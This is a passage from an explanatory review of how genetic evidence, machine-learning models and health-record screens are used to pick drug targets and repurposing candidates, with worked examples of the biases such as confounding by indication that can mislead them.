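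The chance that a newly discovered gene will yield a drug is much lower, because most genes never enter this comparison. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues found that four of the 19 genes behind single-gene forms of diabetes or related syndromes were targets of approved drugs, compared with two of the 645 genes that recent GWAS had added.

Two later studies repeated the comparison. Tsepilov and colleagues used a different trial database, left out cancer, and found a ratio of 2.76. In *ct-validation*, Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the original analysis and found a ratio of 2.63, but it fell to 1.52 when they pooled several public sources of trial data.

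| Study | Genetic support and trial data | Relative success |
|---|---|---|
| Minikel and colleagues | Any inherited variant, commercial database | 2.6 |
| Minikel and colleagues | Single-gene disease, commercial database | 3.7 |
| Kostiuk and colleagues | Original data, rebuilt | 2.63 |
| Kostiuk and colleagues | Public genetic data, pooled public trial data | 1.52 |
| Tsepilov and colleagues | GWAS, one curated public database | 2.76 |
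| Tsepilov and colleagues | Variant that alters the protein, gene linked to 2–5 disease areas | 4.8 |

The ratio fell to 1.52 partly because the pooled data include a broader and less precise list of indications, and because many more pairs count as successes, which leaves less room for a large ratio. The 4.8 deserves caution because Tsepilov and colleagues chose the definition behind it after seeing which kinds of support did best in the same data.

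All these studies are retrospective, and most of the genetic support was found after the drug programme had begun. *Human genetics as a model for target validation* points out that a successful drug may prompt geneticists to study its target, in which case the success led to the genetic support. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested whether earlier genetic evidence predicted later success. The evidence did predict success for single-gene diseases, which is the best answer so far to this objection.

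The same problem makes it easy to overstate what genetics has already achieved. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* reports that about 60% of the drugs approved in the decade before 2022 had genetic support. But *Twenty years of genome-wide association studies* cites a review that found only 40 findings from inherited genetics that had led to new drugs, 36 of them for rare conditions and four for common diseases. Most of the supported drugs would have been developed without the genetic evidence. The PCSK9 discovery dates from 2003, before the first genome-wide association study.

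Minikel and colleagues also ignored the direction of the effect, because most of their sources did not record it. Evidence that people are worse off with less of a protein would therefore count as support for a drug that blocks it. The database also has errors. *Does genetic evidence really increase drug success by 2-3×?* notes that the database lists statins' target as a success in three almost identical cholesterol disorders, which could inflate the ratio. The database also classes PCSK9 as unsupported for acute coronary syndrome, because the matching software did not rate that syndrome as similar enough to ischaemic heart disease. Random mistakes of this kind would usually push the ratio towards 1.

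Targets with genetic support may also differ from the rest in ways unrelated to genetics, such as belonging to diseases where drugs succeed more often. When Tsepilov and colleagues adjusted for disease area and the size of the genetic studies, their odds ratio fell from 3.62 to 3.14. Evidence from failed trials also suggests that genetic support is an advantage. In *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, trials that stopped early were less likely to have genetic support, with an odds ratio of 0.73. The advantage is probably real, but the exact figure of 2.6 is too uncertain for a company to base its budget on.

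### Ranking genes with machine learning

A model that predicted good targets directly would need many examples of targets that had succeeded and failed. Ian Dunham, then director of the research consortium Open Targets, told EMBL, the European laboratory that helps to run it, that "there isn't enough training data" for such a model. The consortium instead trained a model on the narrower question of which gene near a GWAS variant is responsible for the association.

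The model, called locus-to-gene, scores each nearby gene from 0 to 1. Its inputs include the gene's distance from the variant, whether the variant alters the gene's protein, and whether the variant seems to change how active the gene is. Open Targets trained the current version on gene–disease pairs supported by experts or strong genetic evidence, plus the targets of drugs that had reached late-stage trials. Tsepilov and colleagues report that the model found 65% of the correct genes in data kept out of training, using a cut-off score of 0.5.

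Ji and colleagues tested whether this helps to predict drug approvals. They compared launched drugs with abandoned ones across 992 target-indication pairs in which the target lay near a GWAS variant for the disease. Genes that the model favoured had 3.40 times the odds of approval (95% confidence interval 2.35 to 4.93). The simpler method of choosing the gene nearest the variant gave an odds ratio of 3.76 (2.59 to 5.47).

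The model therefore did no better than choosing the nearest gene, even though its training data included some successful drug targets. It chooses the nearest gene about four times in five, which limits how much the two methods can differ. Companies may also have favoured nearby genes, which would make the simple rule look more accurate than it is, although Ji and colleagues tried to adjust for a target's popularity.

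In their study, evidence that a variant changes a gene's activity did not predict approval, with an odds ratio of 0.90 (0.53 to 1.53). *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* reports a more favourable result for such evidence. The ratio for approval was 1.57 when a variant seemed to affect both the disease and a molecule such as a gene's product, compared with 2.84 for variants likely to damage the protein itself. A variant that changes a protein leaves much less doubt about which protein to target.

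### Predicting disease in people without a diagnosis

Some of the controls in a GWAS have the disease but no diagnosis in their records, which weakens the comparison. MILTON, a machine-learning system from the drug company AstraZeneca, is designed to find them. In *Disease prediction with multi-omics and biomarkers empowers case–control genetic discoveries* (2024), Garg, Karpinski and colleagues applied it to 3,213 diagnosis codes in UK Biobank. For each code, the system learns how people with the diagnosis differ from everyone else on 67 measures, mostly blood tests. It then picks out undiagnosed people who resemble the patients. The researchers add these people to the cases and repeat the genetic analysis.

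The predictions vary widely in quality. The AUC, a ranking score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was at least 0.9 for 121 codes and at least 0.7 for 1,091, but predictions for many other codes were not much better than chance. To check that the system finds real patients, Garg and colleagues trained it only on diagnoses made before 2018. For 97% of the 1,740 codes they could test, people with a high predicted probability were more likely than others to receive the diagnosis later.

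They counted rare variants likely to affect each gene's protein and compared the counts between cases and controls, using 484,230 genomes. With the enlarged groups, they reproduced 236 of the 270 associations found with recorded diagnoses alone and found 182 new ones. They set aside another 1,047 because the gene was already known to affect one of the blood tests used in the prediction.

Garg and colleagues then checked the new associations in FinnGen, a Finnish biobank. In a study of common variants for 14 diagnoses, 39% of the new associations had the same direction of effect there and met the lenient threshold of p < 0.05, compared with 93% of those from recorded diagnoses. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%, so many of the new associations are probably real, but they are much less reliable than those from recorded diagnoses.

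### Variants for the predictor instead of the disease

If a model predicts a disease from a blood test, a genetic study of its predictions will also find variants that affect the test result but have nothing to do with the disease. The 1,047 associations that Garg and colleagues set aside illustrate this problem.

*Valid inference for machine learning-assisted genome-wide association studies* (2024) shows this with type 2 diabetes. The researchers ran a GWAS on the recorded diagnoses of 408,325 people in UK Biobank as a reference. They then trained a model on a quarter of these people, hid the diagnoses of the rest, and ran a second GWAS on the model's predictions for them. 81% of the DNA regions that the second GWAS identified did not reach the usual strict threshold in the reference GWAS.

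That figure exaggerates the problem, because a real but weak association can easily miss a strict threshold. But 17% failed even at p < 0.05, as did 16% in a separate diabetes study with 74,124 cases.

The model relied most heavily on HbA1c, a blood test for the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached. Doctors use it to diagnose diabetes because it rises with blood sugar. It also rises when red blood cells live longer, since they have more time to collect sugar. The GWAS on the model's predictions therefore found variants that affect red blood cells and have no apparent link to blood sugar or diabetes. A company that picked its target from these variants could develop a drug that improved the test result without treating the disease.

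Common checks would have missed this. The genetic effects on predicted and recorded diabetes had a correlation of 0.99 across the whole genome. A few falsely associated variants barely change this correlation, but a drug developer may be interested in one of them.

The researchers' correction, POP-GWAS, applies the prediction-powered inference described earlier to each variant's estimated effect. For example, a variant that affects only red blood cells has an effect of about zero on true diabetes. Its effect on predicted diabetes might be about 0.05, both in people whose true status is known and in everyone else. These two values cancel, so the corrected effect is about zero. In the diabetes test, POP-GWAS found 13 regions, all of which the reference study confirmed, while an analysis of only the people with known status found six.

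The predictions can add only a limited amount of information. If their correlation with the true values is 0.6, adding predictions for even an unlimited number of extra people is equivalent to having only about 56% more people with known status. A study of bone density had scans for 40,403 people and predictions for another 367,749. Adding the predictions was equivalent to having 10% to 51% more scans, depending on the part of the skeleton.

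POP-GWAS cannot help when the record is wrong about who has diabetes. MILTON was built for that situation, but its filter misses genes whose effect on a blood test is too weak to pass the threshold. The safest course is to test some of the patients thought to have undiagnosed disease.

### Dividing a disease into subtypes

One diagnosis can cover several diseases with different causes, which makes each cause harder to find. Suppose 40% of patients with one subtype carry a variant, compared with 30% of other patients and of healthy people. If the subtype makes up a fifth of cases, 32% of all patients carry the variant, so the difference from healthy people shrinks from ten percentage points to two. Detecting a difference one fifth as large takes roughly 25 times as many patients. Studying the subtype alone is therefore far more efficient, even though it has only a fifth of the cases.

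Machine learning can suggest disease subtypes by clustering patients. In a common method, the software randomly assigns patients to a chosen number of groups, calculates the average patient in each, moves everyone to the group whose average they most resemble, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. If the user chooses five groups, the software will return five, even if the patients differ only by degree. The groups may also reflect how advanced the disease is, what treatment patients take, or how many tests their hospital orders.

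Subtypes are more useful for choosing a target if they also appear at other hospitals and differ in their genetics or their response to drugs. In asthma, for example, Srivastava suggests that researchers could compare patients' counts of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, with how often they have attacks and how they respond to antibody drugs. MILTON groups diseases with similar blood results, which may suggest a shared cause, but it does not divide patients with the same disease into subtypes.

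### Who takes part in biobanks

Most genetic evidence still comes from people of European ancestry. Garg and colleagues had usable MILTON models for 2,371 diagnosis codes in Europeans, 271 in South Asians, 179 in people of African ancestry and nine in East Asians. Outside the European group, the genetic analysis produced only eight significant associations, all in South Asians. In the cannabis study, the researchers left out the 29% of biobank participants they did not classify as European, because the other groups were too small.

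This limits which targets researchers can find, since a variant that is rare in Europe may be common elsewhere. Tsepilov and colleagues report that 30% of disease-linked genes first appeared in studies where fewer than 90% of participants were of non-Finnish European ancestry. (That category includes Finnish studies, so it overstates the contribution of people from outside Europe.)

Biobank participants are also volunteers, and people who are very ill or short of time are less likely to join. If a variant influences who joins, for instance through its effect on education, it can be associated with a disease among participants even when the two are not associated in the population. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, so it will have few carriers of any variant that often kills people before 40. The random inheritance of variants at conception does not prevent these biases, because the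 selection happens decades later.

The same problem arises within a biobank when only some participants take a test. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* explains that predicting the missing scores can make the sample more representative, but warns against treating predicted scores as interchangeable with measured ones.

### What companies' trials have shown

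Bayer's drug asundexian blocks factor XI, a protein involved in blood clotting. People born with too little factor XI have fewer dangerous clots, apparently without more bleeding. Mendelian randomisation supported the target by linking genetic variants that lower factor XI to fewer ischaemic strokes, which clots cause, and no increase in bleeding within the brain. *Does genetic evidence really increase drug success by 2-3×?* reports a similar result from a later phase 3 trial, in which asundexian reduced further strokes without increasing major bleeding in people who had already had an ischaemic stroke not caused by a clot from the heart.

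Asundexian was less successful in atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots in the heart. Bayer stopped a phase 3 trial in 2023 because the drug prevented fewer strokes than apixaban, an established treatment. The genetic evidence suggested that lowering factor XI would prevent strokes, but it could not show whether Bayer's dose would work better than apixaban.

AstraZeneca's use of MILTON is at a much earlier stage. The company has made MILTON's associations publicly available, and Garg and colleagues write that the new ones still need to be confirmed by experiments.

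## How do health records help to choose a disease for a drug?

If people with early memory problems develop Alzheimer's disease less often after starting a certain blood pressure drug, that drug might be worth testing against Alzheimer's. Researchers can search health records for such effects in hundreds of drugs at once. By contrast, most well-known new uses for existing drugs were found through luck, an insight into pharmacology or laboratory screening, according to *Framework for identifying drug repurposing candidates from observational healthcare data* (2020).

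### Screening every drug in a database

The search is a loop:

1. List the drugs in the database, treating all brands with the same active ingredient as one drug.
2. For each drug, find patients who have the disease (or are at risk of it) and start the drug, plus a comparison group who start a different one.
3. Weight the patients so that the two groups have similar ages, illnesses and other prescriptions.
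4. Follow both groups from the first prescription and estimate the drug's effect on the disease, for example as a hazard ratio.
5. Discard drugs whose groups stay unbalanced or whose results could easily be chance, and rank the rest.
6. Repeat the search in a second database and keep the drugs that do well in both.

Steps 2 to 4 are a form of target trial emulation, in which researchers specify the randomised trial they would like to run and imitate it with health records.

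The weights in step 3 come from the propensity score $e(x)$, the estimated probability that a patient with characteristics $x$ receives the drug:

$$w = \frac{1}{e(x)} \text{ for users}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 - e(x)} \text{ for the comparison group}$$

Suppose a drug has no effect, and doctors give it to 80 of 100 older patients and 20 of 100 younger ones. The disease develops in 20% of the older patients and 10% of the younger ones. The rate is therefore 18% among users and 12% among non-users, so the drug looks harmful. Weighting corrects this by counting each older user 1.25 times and each younger user five times, so that the users represent 100 older and 100 younger patients. Among non-users, each older patient counts five times and each younger patient 1.25 times. Both rates become 15%. The false effect would remain if the database did not record age.

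To check the balance, researchers divide the difference between the groups' averages for each characteristic by its standard deviation. In both of the large screens described below, a characteristic passes if the result is at most 0.1, and the whole comparison passes if no more than 2% of characteristics fail. A comparison with 267 characteristics can therefore pass even if five of them, possibly including age, fail.

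### A screen for coronary disease

Liu, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *When deep learning meets causal inference*, ran such a screen on MarketScan, a US database of insurance claims. They identified 1.18 million people with coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart, and looked for drugs that lowered their risk of heart failure or stroke. Of the 1,353 drugs in the data, only 55 met the study's requirements. The researchers estimated propensity scores with an LSTM, a neural network that reads each patient's diagnoses and prescriptions in order.

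Sixteen drugs passed the tests for balance and statistical significance, and nine of them seemed to help. Three of the nine were already labelled for coronary disease. Liu and colleagues presented the other six as candidates for repurposing: metoprolol, fenofibrate, hydrochlorothiazide, pravastatin, simvastatin and valsartan. Doctors already prescribed all six for high blood pressure, chest pain or abnormal blood fats, so these are hardly discoveries. The method picked out plausible heart drugs, which is reassuring, but a company would have learned little about where to look next.

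The seven drugs that seemed harmful show how much confounding remained after weighting. Users of spironolactone had 39 more bad outcomes per 100 patients than the comparison group before weighting, and 19 more after it. Furosemide and carvedilol showed the same pattern. Doctors prescribe all three drugs for heart failure, so many users probably had early signs of it when they started treatment. This is confounding by indication, in which the reason for prescribing a drug also predicts the outcome.

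### A screen for Alzheimer's disease

In *High-throughput target trial emulation for Alzheimer's disease drug repurposing with real-world data*, Zang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to improve on the design used by Liu and colleagues. They objected that the earlier screen selected patients partly by the treatment they took during follow-up, which nobody could have known at the start. The screen also did not adjust for patients who left the database, and it relied on one database and randomly chosen comparison drugs.

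Their own screen covered people aged 50 or over with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), problems with memory or thinking that are less severe than dementia. It included 73,927 people from OneFlorida, a collection of EHRs mostly from Florida, and 424,961 from MarketScan. Only 66 of the 1,825 drugs in OneFlorida and 246 of the 2,489 in MarketScan had at least 500 eligible users.

For each drug, Zang and colleagues emulated 100 trials. In half, the comparison patients had started another drug chosen at random. In the other half, they had started a drug from the same therapeutic class, so their illnesses were more likely to resemble those of the patients taking the drug under study. Follow-up lasted up to five years, and the outcome was a recorded diagnosis of Alzheimer's.

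Zang and colleagues tried four kinds of propensity model, including the LSTM. Logistic regression, the simplest, balanced the groups best. They also found that tuning the models in the usual way, by how well they predict new cases, worked badly for this purpose. A model that predicted prescriptions perfectly would give every user a score of 1 and everyone else 0, which would leave nobody to compare. The researchers therefore chose the settings that left the fewest characteristics unbalanced, and used predictive accuracy only to break ties.

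Five drugs came out ahead in both databases:

| Drug | Common use | Hazard ratio, OneFlorida | Hazard ratio, MarketScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabapentin | Seizures, nerve pain | 0.76 (0.73–0.77) | 0.79 (0.77–0.81) |
| Atorvastatin | High cholesterol | 0.74 (0.73–0.76) | 0.92 (0.90–0.94) |
| Pantoprazole | Excess stomach acid | 0.81 (0.80–0.83) | 0.94 (0.92–0.96) |
| Omeprazole | Excess stomach acid | 0.86 (0.84–0.88) | 0.91 (0.89–0.94) |
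| Fluticasone | Asthma, nasal allergy | 0.92 (0.89–0.95) | 0.86 (0.84–0.87) |

The 95% confidence intervals in brackets are much too narrow because they describe the average across a drug's emulated trials, which all draw on the same pool of users. Running 1,000 emulations instead of 100 would narrow the intervals further, even though the number of users would stay the same.

Changing the study design altered the results much more than these intervals suggest. When the researchers compared fluticasone only with drugs of its own class, its apparent benefit in OneFlorida disappeared (hazard ratio 1.02). In OneFlorida, the hazard ratio for the asthma drug albuterol was 1.09 after adjustment for all 267 characteristics, and 0.85 after adjustment for a smaller set chosen for their likely causal role. Two years after patients started the antidepressant escitalopram, the ratio was 0.70 in OneFlorida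 and 1.56 in MarketScan. Requiring agreement between two databases removes some of these unstable results, but not a bias that both databases share, such as one that arises because doctors everywhere prescribe a drug to the same kind of patient.

*Critical real‐world patient data observation of repurposable drugs* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used MarketScan to screen a shorter list, limited to approved drugs that had already entered Alzheimer's trials. Only six of 49 drugs showed a consistent benefit among 316,364 people with mild cognitive impairment, and 11 of 55 did so among 2.4 million people aged 70 or over. That is a low yield for drugs that had all seemed promising enough to test in a trial.

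Cheng and colleagues also compared pairs of drugs with similar uses. In people with MCI, the hazard ratio for bupropion against escitalopram, both antidepressants, was 0.57 (0.49 to 0.66). Bupropion may protect the brain, escitalopram may harm it, or doctors may prefer escitalopram for patients whose low mood is an early sign of dementia. The 2023 screen used overlapping years of MarketScan and found a raised risk after escitalopram, which makes protection by bupropion a less convincing explanation.

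### Checking candidates from other sources

Researchers can also get a list of candidate drugs elsewhere and use records only to test them. In *Leveraging generative AI to prioritize drug repurposing candidates for Alzheimer's disease* (2024), Yan, Grabowska and colleagues got their list from ChatGPT, running GPT-4, in May 2023. They asked it for the 20 most promising existing drugs, then asked it to check its list against their instructions. They repeated this ten times, got 59 different drugs in total, and took the ten that appeared most often.

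They tested these in records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and from the All of Us programme. For each drug, they matched people who had taken it by age 65 with people who never had, and followed both groups from that age for up to ten years. The combined hazard ratio for Alzheimer's was 0.67 (0.55 to 0.81) for the diabetes drug metformin, 0.84 (0.73 to 0.98) for the cholesterol drug simvastatin, and 0.76 (0.60 to 0.95) for the blood pressure drug losartan.

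Only the metformin result is statistically strong. The simvastatin and losartan results would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing ten drugs, and losartan users had a higher risk than non-users in All of Us. Two of the ten drugs, bexarotene and nilotinib, had too few Alzheimer's cases to test in either database. Yan and colleagues also matched people on how long their records continued after 65. Nobody knows that length at 65, and it depends partly on who dies, so matching on it may have distorted the comparison. They could not fully balance the groups for metformin or simvastatin.

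The language model saved the researchers much reading, but its list was not new evidence. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that it favoured drugs that papers already mentioned often alongside Alzheimer's. Li and Gozes (2026), in *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer’s disease*, warn that treating such a list as support for those papers counts the same literature twice. Newer models can process more papers and draw better inferences from them, but the objection still applies when their only input is published work.

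Laboratory and genetic data give a more independent starting point. Li and Gozes describe a study that picked sildenafil (Viagra) because its targets lie close to Alzheimer's-related proteins on a map of how proteins interact. In insurance claims for 7.23 million people, sildenafil users had a 69% lower rate of Alzheimer's. The reviewers think an effect that large is implausible for an observational estimate.

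Records have given more consistent support to semaglutide and related diabetes drugs. One team emulated seven trials in a network of 116 million US patient records and found fewer first diagnoses of Alzheimer's with semaglutide than with each of seven other diabetes treatments. The results of a British study of the same drug class were less clear. The hazard ratio for dementia was 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) in the analysis of everyone who started treatment, and 0.79 (0.64 to 0.97) in the analysis of only the time people stayed on the drug. People who keep taking a drug may be healthier to begin with, so the lower ratio may not reflect a benefit from the drug. Two phase 3 trials have since found that semaglutide does not slow early symptomatic Alzheimer's, although they did not test whether it prevents the disease.

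Few proposed drugs have been checked even this much. In a review of Alzheimer's repurposing from 2012 to 2022, five of the 124 studies (4%) checked drugs in health records. Talukdar and colleagues give this 4% as a share of drugs, but it is a share of studies. Li and Gozes found no repurposed drug nominated by computational methods that had proved effective in a phase 3 Alzheimer's trial up to July 2026.

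### Gabapentin and acid-suppressing drugs since the 2023 screen

Gabapentin had the most consistent result of the five drugs in the 2023 screen, with a risk more than 20% lower in both databases. But published evidence already pointed in the opposite direction. *The association of gabapentin initiation and neurocognitive changes in older adults* (2022) followed research volunteers with normal cognition and found that those who started gabapentin were more likely to decline over the next two years. *The association between Gabapentin or Pregabalin use and the risk of dementia* (Huang, Pan and Yang, 2023) used Taiwanese insurance data and found a hazard ratio for dementia of 1.45 with use of gabapentin or pregabalin, a closely related drug.

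Levine, Sargent and colleagues (2025) screened drugs in UK Biobank and checked the results in All of Us (*MEDICATION EXPOSURE AND NEURODEGENERATIVE DISEASE RISK ACROSS NATIONAL BIOBANKS*). In UK Biobank, the hazard ratio for dementia after gabapentin was 1.31, adjusted for epilepsy, depression and other conditions that might lead to a prescription. Eghrari and colleagues (2025) compared 26,416 matched adults who had chronic pain. Dementia and mild cognitive impairment (MCI) were both more common among patients with six or more gabapentin prescriptions, according to HealthDay's *Gabapentin for back pain linked to increased risk for dementia, MCI* (2025). A review in SpineLine puts the threshold at two prescriptions and gives risk ratios of 1.29 (1.18 to 1.40) for dementia and 1.85 (1.63 to 2.10) for MCI. About one extra person in 100 received each diagnosis.

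Much of the conflict between these studies may arise because they asked different questions. Zang and colleagues started with people who already had MCI, which has many causes. Suppose 30% of those with early Alzheimer's are diagnosed with it within five years, compared with 5% of those whose memory problems come from something else, such as pain or poor sleep. If 60% of the comparison patients have early Alzheimer's, 20% of the group will be diagnosed. If only 45% of gabapentin users have it, because their memory problems more often come from pain, about 16% will be diagnosed. The risk ratio would then be 0.81, close to what the screen found, even if gabapentin had no effect.

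The choice of comparison group could also make gabapentin look better than it is. Gabapentin is an anti-seizure drug, so some patients on similar drugs have epilepsy, which studies have linked to dementia. Zang and colleagues also counted only Alzheimer's diagnoses, whereas the later studies counted dementia of any kind.

Other biases could make gabapentin look harmful. Levine and colleagues note that doctors sometimes use it for the behavioural symptoms of dementia, so undiagnosed dementia may be the reason for the prescription. Their screen also linked donepezil, a treatment for dementia, to a higher risk of developing dementia, which shows how strong this effect can be. Patients with many prescriptions also see doctors more often, so they have more chances to be diagnosed. Eghrari and colleagues could not account for dose or length of use, according to the BMJ Group (2025).

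Some of the harm may be real. The 2022 study cites a randomised crossover trial in which gabapentin worsened attention and mental speed in healthy adults. Such an effect could lead doctors to diagnose cognitive impairment in patients who have no lasting brain damage. Nobody has shown that gabapentin causes dementia, but the case for testing it as a treatment is now weak.

Findings on the acid-suppressing drugs pantoprazole and omeprazole already conflicted before the biobank screen. Zang and colleagues call the earlier literature contradictory and cite a 2020 meta-analysis that found no association with dementia. In the screen, Levine and colleagues found no replicated association for omeprazole when they counted any use before diagnosis and adjusted for other conditions. When they counted only people who had first taken it at least ten years before diagnosis, death or the end of the study,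 users had a lower risk of dementia.

That last result is hard to trust because, excluding drugs for dementia and Parkinson's disease, every drug association that replicated in the ten-year analysis looked protective, including those for two common antibiotics, amoxicillin and ciprofloxacin. A person who took omeprazole and developed dementia eight years later would not count as a long-ago user, so the definition excludes some dementia cases among users. Pantoprazole, the stronger of the two candidates in 2023, showed no such association.

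In the same study, 157 of 480 drug–disease pairs had associations that appeared in both biobanks. After Levine and colleagues adjusted for related diagnoses, to account for the reasons the drugs were prescribed, 22 pairs still had associations in both. Only ten of those involved drugs other than treatments for dementia or Parkinson's.

### Predicting new uses from a knowledge graph

Health records contain too little data on rarely used drugs or rare diseases for a screen. Researchers can instead predict new uses for drugs from a knowledge graph, a network of known facts that links drugs, proteins, genes and diseases through relationships such as "this drug blocks this protein".

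A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it using the lists of the node's neighbours. Drugs with similar connections get similar numbers. The model then combines a drug's numbers with a disease's numbers to score how likely the drug is to treat the disease. To train the model, researchers hide some of the known drug-disease treatment pairs and adjust the model until it scores them above random pairs. TxGNN, published in 2024, uses this approach to rank drugs even for diseases with no treatment, using information from similar diseases.

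TxGNN's developers compared its rankings with prescriptions in a large hospital system's records and found that they tended to agree. Such a comparison tests whether people with a disease take the drug more often than other people do. If 4% of patients with the disease and 2% of everyone else take it, the odds ratio is about 2. A high ratio for the model's top-ranked drugs shows that the model has learned something about medical practice.

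Agreement between a model's recommendations and doctors' prescriptions is weak evidence that a drug works, because it does not measure whether patients got better. Doctors may have read the same research that was used to build the model's graph. Patients may be taking the drug for a second illness that often accompanies the first, or the drug may cause the disease. Doctors may also prescribe a drug that does not work. Levine and colleagues report that doctors often gave the antidepressant mirtazapine to people with dementia to calm agitation, until studies suggested that it did not work and linked it to more deaths. If a model had recommended mirtazapine for this use, a test on older records would have counted the recommendation as correct.

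Models also disagree with one another. *Bridging the Computational-Experimental Gap* (2025) compared TxGNN with two other methods for Alzheimer's, merged their suggestions into a list of 90 drugs, and used a language model to review the list against the literature. The review makes the list easier to work through, but it isn't a fully independent check because the literature overlaps with the facts in TxGNN's knowledge graph.

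### Narrowing the indication to those who benefit most

An indication specifies a group of patients as well as a disease. If a drug halves deaths in a quarter of patients and does nothing for the others, and all have the same risk, it will cut deaths by only an eighth overall. A trial that enrolled only the quarter who benefit could be far smaller. Researchers therefore try to estimate the effect for patients with particular characteristics:

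$$\tau(x) = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x]$$

Here $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are a patient's outcomes with and without the drug. One simple method, the S-learner, trains a single model to predict the outcome from the patient's characteristics and treatment. The researcher then uses the model to make two predictions per patient, one with the drug and one without, and subtracts the second from the first.

*Optimizing Clinical Trial Protocols Using EHR-Derived Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used Mayo Clinic records to imitate DAPA-HF, a randomised trial of dapagliflozin, a drug for diabetes and heart failure. In the trial, which included 4,744 people with heart failure, the drug reduced deaths, with a hazard ratio of 0.83 (0.71 to 0.97). In the Mayo records the ratio was 1.68 (0.83 to 3.41), which suggests harm but is too imprecise to show whether the drug helped or harmed.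 Only 149 patients in the records had taken dapagliflozin, compared with 8,865 who had not.

The researchers then split the patients into two groups at a cut-off in the predicted effect. The hazard ratio was 0.20 (0.09 to 0.48) in the group with the more favourable predictions and 6.68 (2.76 to 16.17) in the other. If these figures were right, the drug would cut the death rate by four fifths in the first group and multiply it by almost seven in the second.

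Such extreme effects are more likely to come from the method. To find the cut-off, Li and colleagues gave each patient the value

$$Y^* = Y \times \left(\frac{T}{p} - \frac{1-T}{1-p}\right)$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a death, $T$ is 1 for a dapagliflozin user, and $p$ is the share of patients who took the drug. Because $p$ is only 1.65%, a death among users counts as about 60 and a death among non-users as about −1. A few deaths among users can therefore decide where the cut-off falls. The value also uses the same $p$ for every patient, so it does not adjust for the reasons doctors chose the drug.

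The team then turned the split into rules that a trial could use for enrolment. Patients could qualify for the "beneficial" group through several combinations of criteria, including having type 2 diabetes, having had no recent heart attack or stroke, and not taking an MRA (a type of heart failure drug). The criteria for the "harmful" group included taking an MRA and having an irregular heartbeat. The hazard ratio was 0.18 (0.05 to 0.65) in the "beneficial" group and 2.13 (1.01 to 4.48) in the "harmful" group.

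Li and colleagues accepted a rule only if its hazard ratio pointed in the desired direction with p < 0.05, so these results do not confirm the rules. They describe no separate group of patients for testing the rules. Follow-up began at the earliest eligible dapagliflozin prescription for users, but at the latest eligible heart failure prescription for everyone else. Li and colleagues call for validation in other data before anyone designs a trial around the patient groups that the rules define.

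The DAPA-HF trial would provide a much better test because it randomly assigned patients to dapagliflozin or placebo. If the rules are right, patients who fit the "harmful" criteria should have died more often on the drug than on placebo. A company that adopted the rules without this check could exclude patients its drug would help.

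## Why can an accurate model be wrong about what a drug does?

Suppose a drug has no effect on the risk of a heart attack. Doctors see 1,000 patients with severe heart disease, who have a 30% risk, and give the drug to 800 of them. They also see 1,000 patients with mild disease, who have a 10% risk, and give it to 200. The 1,000 treated patients have 240 + 20 = 260 heart attacks (26%), and the 1,000 untreated patients have 60 + 80 = 140 (14%), so the drug appears to almost double the risk.

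A model that predicted 26% for treated patients and 14% for the rest would be accurate, and would stay accurate next year as long as doctors kept prescribing in the same way. But it would be a mistake to read the gap as the drug's effect, because the prescription is only a sign of severe disease. This is confounding by indication, as with the heart failure drugs in the coronary screen by Liu and colleagues.

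Comparing patients of equal severity removes the error, because with or without the drug, severe patients have a 30% risk and mild patients have a 10% risk. But the analyst can make this comparison only if the records include severity, and an imprecise record removes just part of the error. If the record classifies 80% of severe patients and 80% of mild patients correctly, adjusting for it gives risks of 24.4% with the drug and 15.6% without, which leaves nearly three quarters of the false difference.

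### Who takes a drug, and who gets into the data

Drugs that people take to prevent illness can look more effective than they are. Someone who collects a statin prescription every month for ten years may also be more likely to exercise, keep appointments and avoid smoking, and insurance claims record little of this. These healthy users would have fewer heart attacks even without the statin.

A similar error can arise when patients stop taking a drug. As *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* explains, patients in the last stage of cancer may stop taking their other drugs. If the analyst counts them as non-users from then on, their deaths make non-users look more likely to die. Counting everyone as a user from the first prescription onwards avoids this.

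Observational studies once suggested that menopausal hormone therapy protected women against heart disease. Suissa (2012), in *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, cites a 1998 meta-analysis in which women taking combined hormones had a relative risk of coronary heart disease of 0.66. In 2002, a randomised trial of over 16,000 women found a hazard ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63), so the hormones appeared to raise the risk.

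The results conflicted partly because some studies compared non-users with women who had already taken hormones for some time. Women who had a heart attack soon after starting were less likely to be in the user group, so it over-represented women who had tolerated the drug well. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026) call this prevalent user bias in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*. They report that another team reanalysed the data from one of these studies, comparing women who started hormones with women who did not, and found a raised risk similar to the trial's.

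A drug can also look harmful because people take it for the first symptoms of an undiagnosed disease. *AI-Based Approach Crunches Real-World Data To Emulate Clinical Trials* (Borfitz, 2021) gives the example of a painkiller blamed for the tumour that was causing the pain. Suppose 100 in every 10,000 people normally receive a cancer diagnosis within five years. If another 50 in every 10,000 new painkiller users already have a painful tumour, the painkiller will seem to raise the risk of cancer by half. Researchers can try to correct for this by ignoring diagnoses in the first year after the prescription, but that works poorly for Alzheimer's disease, which can develop for many years before diagnosis.

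The way patients enter a database can also create a false effect. Suppose a diabetes drug has no effect on heart failure but makes some users vomit badly. Among 10,000 users and 10,000 non-users, 10% of each group have heart failure. In a given year, 22% of the non-users with heart failure and 2% of the other non-users are admitted to hospital. Among users, vomiting raises both rates by five percentage points. A database of the hospital's admitted patients will contain 400 non-users, of whom 55% have heart failure, and 900 users, of whom 30% do. The drug seems to prevent heart failure because the extra patients its side effects bring into the data are mostly people without heart failure.

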